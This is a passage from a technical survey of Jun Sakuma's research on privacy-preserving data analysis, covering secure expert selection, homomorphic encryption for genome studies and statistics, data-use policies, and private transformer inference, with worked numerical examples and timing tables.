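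Guichemerre and colleagues do not cite the 2009 protocol. The closest earlier work they name is a 2019 protocol by Sangers and colleagues for detecting fraud across banks, which also uses additively homomorphic encryption with one ciphertext per node. In their tests on a network of 25,000 nodes, the 2019 protocol sent less data in every iteration, and Poppy's computing time became competitive only after the first few iterations. They expect the amount of data Poppy sends to become competitive at around 300,000 nodes, where its ciphertexts would be nearly full.

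PrivateRank, the older approach, still seems reasonable for plain PageRank on networks of moderate size. On a network with 10,876 nodes and 39,994 links, one variant of Poppy took 11.5 hours for the first iteration and about 1.7 hours for later ones. PrivateRank takes about 7 milliseconds per link, so updating the same network would take roughly five minutes of computation in total. This comparison is rough, and using today's longer keys would narrow the gap.

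### Choosing an expert by hidden weights

Forecasters may also want to keep their advice secret. In *Online Prediction with Privacy*, Sakuma and Arai (2010) give the examples of investors who predict a stock price every day and hospitals that predict disease outbreaks. The investors could do better by combining their predictions, as could the hospitals, but a prediction can reveal an investor's method or information about a hospital's patients.

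When privacy is not required, a standard solution is exponential weighting. After each outcome, every expert receives a loss between 0 and 1. An expert's weight is e^(−ηL), where L is its total loss so far and η is the learning rate. The learner follows one expert chosen at random, with probability proportional to weight. With 10 experts and 1,000 predictions, the recommended η is about 0.068, so ten extra mistakes cut an expert's weight roughly in half.

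The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's expected total loss minus that of the best expert. With N experts and T predictions, exponential weighting guarantees regret of at most √(2T ln N), which is about 68 in this case. If the learner sees only the losses of the experts it follows, it needs a method such as Exp3. The bound for Exp3 is 2√(e − 1) · √(NT ln N), or about 398, which is weak because the total loss cannot exceed 1,000.

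Sakuma and Arai wanted the better bound without showing the learner any losses. Each expert knows its own losses and can compute its own weight, so only the random choice is difficult. They describe this choice as an "oblivious roulette", in which a player spins a wheel without seeing it and the experts are the dealers. In each round, every dealer offers its prediction with probability equal to its weight and otherwise offers a blank. The player picks a dealer uniformly at random and plays again if the offer is blank.

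Suppose four experts have weights of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 1.6. In any round, the player gets the first expert's prediction with probability 0.8/4 = 0.2 and some prediction with probability 1.6/4 = 0.4. The player therefore ends up with the first expert's prediction half the time, and with the others' predictions with probabilities 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, in proportion to their weights. The game lasts 1/0.4 = 2.5 rounds on average. With N experts, the average is N divided by the sum of the weights. The paper's text omits the N, which would give an impossible 0.625 rounds here, but the proof of its first lemma implies the correct formula.

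Because weights only shrink, the experts have to rescale them from time to time. With η = 0.068, an expert that has been wrong 250 times has a weight of about 4 · 10⁻⁸. If that were the best expert, the game would last more than 20 million rounds on average. Sakuma and Arai use generic secure computation to multiply all the weights by the same number, which shortens the game without changing any expert's chances.

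They give two ways to keep the game private. The first uses a small generic computation in each round. The player and the dealers each enter a random number, and the sum selects a dealer without anyone knowing which. The computation then returns either that dealer's prediction or a message to play again.

The second protocol uses additively homomorphic encryption. The player picks a number j from 1 to N and sends it to the dealers in encrypted form. A dealer who makes an offer picks a number a from the same range, and a dealer who makes no offer picks a from outside it. Each dealer then picks a large random number r and computes an encryption of r · (a − j) + y, where y is the dealer's prediction. If a equals j, the first term is zero and the player decrypts y. Otherwise the player sees only a huge random number. One of the dealers shuffles the replies so that the player can't tell whose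 prediction it received, though that dealer could reveal this by colluding with the player.

The second protocol is slightly less private than Sakuma and Arai state. The dealers pick their numbers independently, so two can match j in the same round, and the player then sees both predictions. With the four weights above, this happens in about 13 percent of games. If the player picks between the matches at random, the first expert's chance of being followed also rises from 50 to about 52 percent. The proof of the protocol's output probabilities omits this case.

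Sakuma and Arai measured the learner's computing time per prediction, using 1,024-bit keys:

| Experts | Homomorphic encryption | Generic secure computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8 s | 65 s |
| 8 | 56.4 s | 306 s |
| 32 | 233 s | 1,207 s |

Four minutes for 32 hospitals is acceptable for a daily forecast. The generic version is only about five times slower, because its circuit computes so little. In a simulation with 10 experts and 5,000 predictions, both versions did about as well as ordinary exponential weighting and better than Exp3.

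### Private computation on phones

Most of this work was part of a project that Sakuma led from October 2009 to March 2013 under PRESTO, a funding program of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). According to JST's page *Privacy-preserving data mining from real-world network-structured information*, the project focused on networks because most personal information of the kind "who goes where with whom" has a network structure.

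In the project's final report, Sakuma also describes a protocol for stable matching. Equal numbers of men and women privately rank the members of the other group, and the protocol pairs them so that no man and woman both prefer each other to their assigned partners. It reveals only the pairs. The matching protocol that Sakuma's group presented in 2013 uses only additively homomorphic encryption, and the group ran it on smartphones, tablets and a PC.

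Each person in a private graph is a node, so the software has to be something ordinary people can run. Earlier applications of secure computation assumed a few powerful servers that were always on. The project therefore built Fairy Ring, a framework for Android phones with a small set of basic encrypted operations that developers can combine into tools for everyday group decisions. Sakuma planned to release it on Android's app store and hoped it would help make secure computation a commodity.

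### What the answers give away

These protocols provide input privacy, but their outputs can still reveal a lot. If an untested person has only one contact in the infection network, their final "infected" score is exactly α times the contact's. Arai and Sakuma used α = 0.05, so the score is at least 0.0475 if the contact tested positive and at most 0.0025 if the contact tested negative. The person can therefore work out the contact's test result from their own prediction. Arai and Sakuma acknowledge that the output may leak neighbors' links or labels, especially when those neighbors have few links, and leave the problem to future work.

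Stable matching leaks information in a similar way. If Ann ranked Bob first but the protocol pairs her with Carl, she can conclude that Bob prefers his partner to her, since otherwise the matching would not be stable.

The project addressed this by making the output random in a controlled way, using a form of differential privacy called the exponential mechanism. It gives every possible answer a quality score and picks one at random, with better answers exponentially more likely. Suppose there are two possible answers, with scores of 10 and 8, and one person's data can change a score by at most 1. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1, where ε now measures the privacy loss), the mechanism weights each answer by e to the power of half its score, so it picks the better answer 73 percent of the time.

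The oblivious roulette chooses in proportion to hidden weights. Sakuma and colleagues therefore proposed recasting a private computation as an exponential mechanism and drawing its answer with a roulette under additively homomorphic encryption, so that no one sees the weights. This would combine input and output privacy, but the final report gives no figures for the method's speed or accuracy.

The expert protocol already provides some of this protection. With η at 0.068, changing one past loss by 1 changes any expert's chance of selection by a factor of at most 1.07. But the learner still receives the chosen expert's prediction without noise, and the privacy loss accumulates over 1,000 predictions.

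The project also considered companies that already hold a whole network and want to publish it. The proposed method publishes a simplified version of the network's matrix with added noise. The more it simplifies the matrix, the less noise it needs. Sakuma considered this result important but reported that the algorithm was too slow for large networks.

*Prediction with Expert Advice under Local Differential Privacy* (Jacobsen and Fawaz, 2025), a later paper on private experts, relies on noise alone. Data is randomized before it leaves its owner, so the methods need neither a trusted party nor encryption. Jacobsen and Fawaz tested them on data that hospitals reported during the COVID-19 pandemic, predicting which hospital would have the highest density of COVID patients each week. One of the methods did 1.5 to 3 times better than both a classical algorithm and a leading differentially private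 method that trusts a central party with the raw data.

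## Encrypted analysis in the cloud and the Japanese research that followed

### Encrypting once and leaving the rest to a server

In the protocols for clustering, ranking and prediction, everyone who owns data must also take part in the computation and keep their machines online for every round. From October 2013 to March 2019, Sakuma led a larger project under CREST, a JST program for research teams, that moved most of this computation to the cloud. Hospitals, laboratories or individuals encrypt their data and upload it. A server computes on the encrypted data, which it cannot read, and an analyst who holds the only private key decrypts the result.

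After the upload, the data owners have nothing more to do. This suits genomes especially well. In slides on the project, Sakuma points out that a genome is expensive to analyze but never changes, so one encrypted copy could serve many studies and medical decisions. But the server has a lot of work to do. According to the slides, a single encrypted operation takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, and a single ciphertext takes up 1 to 10 megabytes.

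The owners must also trust the server and the analyst not to collude. The server has everyone's ciphertexts and the analyst has the key, so together they could read all the data, much as a node and the server could in the 2007 clustering protocol.

### Multiplying hidden numbers

With additively homomorphic encryption, the server needs help from a key holder each time it multiplies two encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication, so the server can work alone. Craig Gentry constructed the first such scheme in 2009.

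A toy scheme for single bits shows how encrypted data can be multiplied and added. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the owner adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. Adding 4 and 707 to the bit 1 gives 712, and adding 2 and 404 gives 407. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. The product 712 · 407 = 289,784 leaves a remainder of 15, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1. The sum 1,119 leaves a remainder of 8, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the correct value of 1 + 1 modulo 2.

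The small even numbers are noise. Without them, every encryption of zero would be a multiple of 101, and anyone could find the key from a few ciphertexts. But multiplication makes the noise grow. The remainders above, 5 and 3, multiply to 15. Multiplying by a third encryption of 1, with remainder 7, gives 105. Dividing that by 101 leaves 4, so the result decrypts to 0 instead of 1.

Gentry found a way to reset the noise, but it was slow. Sakuma's group instead used BGV, a scheme named after Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan. Its users choose in advance how many multiplications in a row it must support. BGV works with polynomials instead of whole numbers. Its security depends on a lattice problem called Ring-LWE, which roughly means recovering a secret polynomial from equations with small errors.

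### A million genetic tests in twelve hours

The project's first large application was the genome-wide association study, which looks for places in the genome where one variant is more common among people with a disease. Each such place, called a SNP, needs its own statistical test, but the test requires only a small table of counts. In *Privacy-preserving genome-wide association studies on cloud environment using fully homomorphic encryption* (Lu, Yamada and Sakuma, 2015), the server computes the encrypted counts, and the researcher decrypts them and completes the tests.

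Suppose four people have 2, 1, 0 and 1 copies of a variant, and the first and fourth have the disease. Multiplying the list (2, 1, 0, 1) by (1, 0, 0, 1) entry by entry and adding up gives 3, the number of copies among the patients. A packing method by Yasuda and colleagues gets this total from one encrypted multiplication. It writes the first list as the polynomial 2 + x + x³ and the second, in reverse, as 1 − x. With the rule that x⁴ = −1, the product is

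(2 + x + x³)(1 − x) = 3 − x − x² + x³

and the constant term is the total. The other coefficients mix different people's data, so the server has to mask them before the researcher decrypts the result.

Each test takes three multiplications, and one ciphertext can hold data for 8,192 people. With 10,000 artificial subjects, a million tests took about 12 hours on eight parallel threads. Lu and colleagues estimate that an earlier method, which used three ciphertexts for each genetic data point, would have taken about 2,000 days.

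Sakuma's project report for fiscal 2015, *H27年度 実績報告書*, gives a longer time for the new method of 63 hours for 200,000 SNPs, or 8 hours on eight cores. In its evaluation, JST credits the project with a nearly thousandfold speed-up. That fits the 63-hour figure better than the 12-hour figure, but both comparisons rely on an estimated time for the older method.

### Counts, percentiles and regressions

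The genome study needed only one kind of table. In *Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Analysis*, Lu, Kawasaki and Sakuma (2017) extended the approach to categories such as occupation, ordered values such as age groups, and ordinary numbers.

They used a different packing method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which keeps the packed values separate. The number 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5, so it can stand for the pair (2, 3). Likewise, 4 can stand for (1, 4). Their product, 32, leaves remainders of 2 and 2, which are the products of the two pairs' entries, modulo 3 and 5. BGV allows the same method with polynomials, and in these experiments one ciphertext had up to 4,096 slots for separate values. The server can also rotate the slots or copy one slot into all the others.

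Data owners encode a category as a list of zeros with a 1 in that category's position, so adding the lists gives the count for each category. For ordered values, the 1s run from the value's position to the end of the list, so the sum gives running totals. If the running totals for three possible values are 2, 4 and 6, the median is the second value, because the total first reaches half of the six records there.

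Tables that combine two attributes need every pair of categories. Suppose [a₁, a₂] encodes a person's sex and [b₁, b₂] whether they smoke. The server repeats the first list three times, pads the second with a zero and repeats it twice:

a₁ a₂ a₁ a₂ a₁ a₂
b₁ b₂ 0 b₁ b₂ 0

Multiplying slot by slot gives a₁b₁, a₂b₂, 0, a₂b₁, a₁b₂ and 0, so one multiplication produces all four products. This works because the lengths 2 and 3 have no common factor.

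### Comparing without seeing

Finding a percentile also requires comparing hidden numbers. If a and b are between 1 and D, then a is larger exactly when a − b equals one of the numbers from 1 to D. The server subtracts each of these numbers from the hidden difference, multiplies every result by a random nonzero number and shuffles the order. If a is larger, one result is zero and the others are random nonzero numbers; otherwise, all of them are random nonzero numbers. The method goes back to a 2006 protocol for stable matching built on Paillier's scheme, but packing lets the server test 1,742 candidates in one ciphertext.

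The computation needed for a comparison doubles with every extra bit in the numbers. Lu and colleagues found the method competitive with garbled circuits for numbers below about 16 bits, which is enough for ages or counts of a few thousand people. A more awkward limit is that someone has to decrypt the results to check for a zero, so a comparison usually has to be the last step.

They found a way around this for hiding small counts, as statistical offices do. Suppose the server should reveal a count only if it is above 10, and the hidden count is 12. The server adds a random number, say 500, and sends the analyst an encrypted 512. It also sends two versions of the comparison list, one with 500 added to every entry and one with every entry multiplied by a new random number. The analyst finds the zero in the second version, reads 500 at the same place in the first, and subtracts it from 512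 to get 12. If the count is 10 or less, the second version has no zero, so the count stays hidden. The rule provides some output privacy, although the server never learns which counts it suppressed.

The measured times, on a machine with eight parallel threads, were:

| Statistic | Records | Server | Decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 16 categories by size | about 32,000 | 13.8 s | 41.2 s |
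| Percentile, 100 possible ages | about 32,000 | 321 s | 48.8 s |
| 8 × 6 table, small counts hidden | 4,000 | 287 s | 30 s |
| First principal component, 6 attributes | 32,561 | 141 s | 2.4 s |
| Linear regression, 6 attributes | 32,561 | 873 s | 1.6 s |
| Linear regression, 20 attributes | 1,994 | 10,871 s | 1.8 s |

The regression needs a number from the calculation of the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, so a full regression with six attributes takes about 17 minutes. Extra records add little to this time because the owners multiply their own attributes together before encrypting them, and the server only has to add up the results. Extra attributes add much more because the server has to invert an encrypted matrix without dividing, which produces numbers too long for the software's 60-bit limit. The server therefore repeats the calculation with up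 to eight different moduli and combines the remainders.

These times made encrypted statistics plausible for researchers who can wait an hour for a result. But the parameters gave 80 to 110 bits of security, and meeting today's usual target of 128 bits would make the computations slower.

### Letting people set the rules

A patient might allow a hospital to use their genome for choosing a drug but not for research. Encryption alone cannot enforce this limit, because anyone who obtains the ciphertexts can compute on them. *Outsourced Private Function Evaluation with Privacy Policy Enforcement* (Kunihiro, Lu and colleagues, 2018) lets data owners attach two rules to their data, one for who may compute on it and one for who may receive the result.

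According to the slides, the owner first encrypts the data homomorphically and then locks the ciphertext with an ordinary secret key. Attribute-based encryption protects that key so that only people with specified attributes, such as a medical license, can recover it. An eligible evaluator uses the key to remove the outer lock and computes on the data without being able to read it. The evaluator then locks the result in the same way for eligible recipients.

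Kunihiro and colleagues report that the rules add less than 10 percent to the computing time. Sakuma's earlier slides give about 7 percent for predicting disease risk, 1.4 percent for machine-learning classification and 20 percent for a genetic test. The rules control who can unlock the data, but they cannot stop an evaluator who has unlocked it from keeping the contents. Under a rule such as "until 2023", someone who unlocked the data in 2022 could still keep it after the rule expired.

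A person may not mind that a shop has a record of their spending and a bank has a record of their savings, but still object to anyone linking the two. In *Record Linkage with Record-wise Linkage Policy*, Kaiho, Lu and colleagues (2017) let each person decide, for every pair of databases, whether their records may be linked.

In the simpler version, each person encrypts a table that marks each pair of databases 0 if they allow the link and 1 if they forbid it. When an analyst asks to link two databases, a linkage manager multiplies the relevant entry by a random number and adds the product to the person's encrypted data. If the entry is 0, the data doesn't change, but if it is 1, the analyst gets meaningless values after decryption.

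People can instead list only the pairs of databases they forbid linking, which is more convenient but harder to enforce. If someone forbids linking databases 1 and 3, the two could still be linked through database 2. The manager therefore keeps a history of earlier links and checks whether a new one would complete a chain between a forbidden pair.

With 50 databases, encrypting a person's table takes about 23 seconds, and each person has to do it only once. Both versions need the encrypted table, although the abstract gives the 23 seconds as the time for the second version and under a second for the first.

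The published algorithm also has a flaw. It adds the same random number to both of a person's values, so an analyst who is refused a link can still subtract one result from the other and learn the difference between the values. With a shop record of 5,900 yen and a bank record of 332,000 yen, the analyst learns the difference of 326,100 yen. The accompanying explanation treats the two random numbers as separate, and drawing them separately would solve the problem.

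### From the laboratory to two clinics

The CREST project tested encrypted analysis with real patients. Sakuma reports in *H26年度 実績報告書* that the team rehearsed in fiscal 2014 with a computer in Tsukuba standing in for the hospital and one in Nagoya for the genetics laboratory. The later trial involved two medical institutions, a genetic testing company and 40 participants. The system combined each participant's genome with their clinical data under encryption, estimated their risk of common diseases such as heart attack, and advised them on prevention.

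In its evaluation, JST gave the project an A+ and called this the world's first medical use of secure computation that combines data from several organizations. A trial with 40 people could show whether the system works in a clinic, but little about whether the advice improves health.

### A language model on three servers

In *Privformer* (2023), Akimoto, Fukuchi and colleagues, including Sakuma as last author, returned to secret sharing for a much larger computation. They aimed to run a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, without showing the user's text to the model's owner or the model to the user. Both sides split their data into shares and send them to three servers. The design assumes an honest majority, meaning that at least two of the servers follow the rules and do not pool their shares.

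Transformers are difficult to run this way because of attention, the step that relates each word to every other. For a text of S words, the model computes three tables Q, K and V, and then

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the number of columns in Q and K. The table QKᵀ has S² entries, and softmax needs an exponential for each entry and a division for each row. On the three servers, one multiplication took 1.17 milliseconds, an exponential 9.78 and a division 43.84.

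Akimoto and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and took 6.21 milliseconds. They multiply Q and K by a random table, apply ReLU to get Q′ and K′, and compute

Attention = c · Q′(K′ᵀV)

where c is a constant. Without softmax in the way, the servers can multiply K′ᵀ by V first. For 1,024 words, QKᵀ has more than a million entries, whereas K′ᵀV has only 266 × 64 = 17,024. Attention became about nine times faster at that length and needed a twelfth of the communication.

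The whole model still took 19 minutes to process 64 words with all the servers in one data center region, and 7.23 hours with servers in Ohio, Tokyo and London. The second figure matters more for privacy, given Ohata's objection that servers on one network usually have one administrator. Both times assume semi-honest servers, although the underlying software can also protect against a server that deviates from the protocol. The model was the size of the original 2017 transformer, which is tiny by current standards.

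Ditto, a later system that also runs transformers under multiparty computation, is about five times faster than Privformer on a standard transformer, though part of the difference comes from Privformer's stronger protection against cheating. Privformer also has no efficient way to compute softmax, which makes it hard to use with existing models such as BERT and GPT.

Other researchers have returned to using a single server. *PriTran* (2026) runs transformers on ordinary processors under fully homomorphic encryption, so users need not trust three servers not to collude. The only earlier work mentioned in its abstract was limited to BERT-Tiny, a two-layer model. The main obstacle to this approach is still the amount of computation it requires.

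### What the 2026 lattice results mean for stored genomes

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain problems on structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, notes that these problems include some versions of Ring-LWE, the family on which the encryption in the 2015 and 2017 papers is based.

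The attack needs a large quantum computer, and Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Against the current US standards, the new algorithm would take far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

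CIRG assessed the standards, whose parameters differ from those of homomorphic encryption. It expects the attack to improve but leaves open whether improvements will make practical structured-lattice systems easier to break. That uncertainty matters more for an archive of genomes, which stay sensitive for a lifetime, than for a single survey. Sakuma's earlier protocols would be no safer, because a large quantum computer could factor the numbers that Paillier's scheme depends on.

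### Influence and parallel work in Japan

The most direct evidence of influence comes from other Japanese researchers who modified the early protocols. Aoki and Kikuchi did this for clustering, and Morii did it for ranking. These studies were small, and neither led to a widely used system.

The CREST project brought together five groups in cryptography, machine learning and medicine at four universities, and its final report also lists joint work with researchers outside those groups. Arai, the co-author of the infection and expert protocols, studied what genetic test results reveal about a person's genome. Teruya, of the national research institute AIST, worked on secure computation for Android phones, as the Fairy Ring project had. With the communications institute NICT, the team developed homomorphic encryption that detects mistaken operations, which Emura, Hayashi and colleagues (2017)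 describe in *Mis-operation Resistant Searchable Homomorphic Encryption*.

Credit for such work is hard to divide because Kunihiro's report on a separate research grant also lists both policy enforcement and the mistake-resistant encryption among that grant's results.

Several younger co-authors continued in the field. Wen-jie Lu was a student at Tsukuba during much of the project and is the first author of both the genome study and the 2017 statistics paper. Lu and Sakuma's *More Practical Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning As A Service via Efficient Secure Matrix Multiplication* (2018) then addressed matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in neural networks. Fukuchi, also at Tsukuba, is the second author of *Privformer*.

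The 2017 paper seems to have the clearest successor abroad in *HEaaN-STAT* (2024), a Korean toolkit for encrypted statistics. The toolkit covers the same three kinds of data, and its abstract refers to work from the 2017 conference where Lu and colleagues presented theirs. Its developers tested it on real business data. The ranking protocols have had less visible influence, and even Guichemerre and colleagues do not cite them.

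Much of Japan's secure computation developed separately. NEC built its own three-server systems and published them at leading security conferences from 2016 (NEC, 2018). The company estimates that such methods have become about a thousand times faster since 2012. NTT considers secure computation a key technology for its data-sharing platform. In *Privacy-preserving genomic data analysis for personalized medicine (PRIVAGEN)*, Shimizu of AIST reports on a system for searching genetic data without revealing the query, developed in a project with a Finnish partner.

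CREST also funded rival approaches. Waseda University (2021) describes a project to make data mining under fully homomorphic encryption a thousand times faster. JST's evaluation of a project led by Miyaji at Osaka University covers methods for finding records that several organizations have in common. Sakuma's group stood out mainly for starting from data mining tasks and for taking encrypted genome analysis into clinics.

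Sakuma's own research has since moved towards problems that encryption does not solve. Part of the CREST project had already estimated how much a published disease risk or test statistic reveals about the people whose data it was computed from. Later work has dealt with differential privacy, fairness in automated decisions, and attacks that extract information from trained models or cause them to make mistakes.
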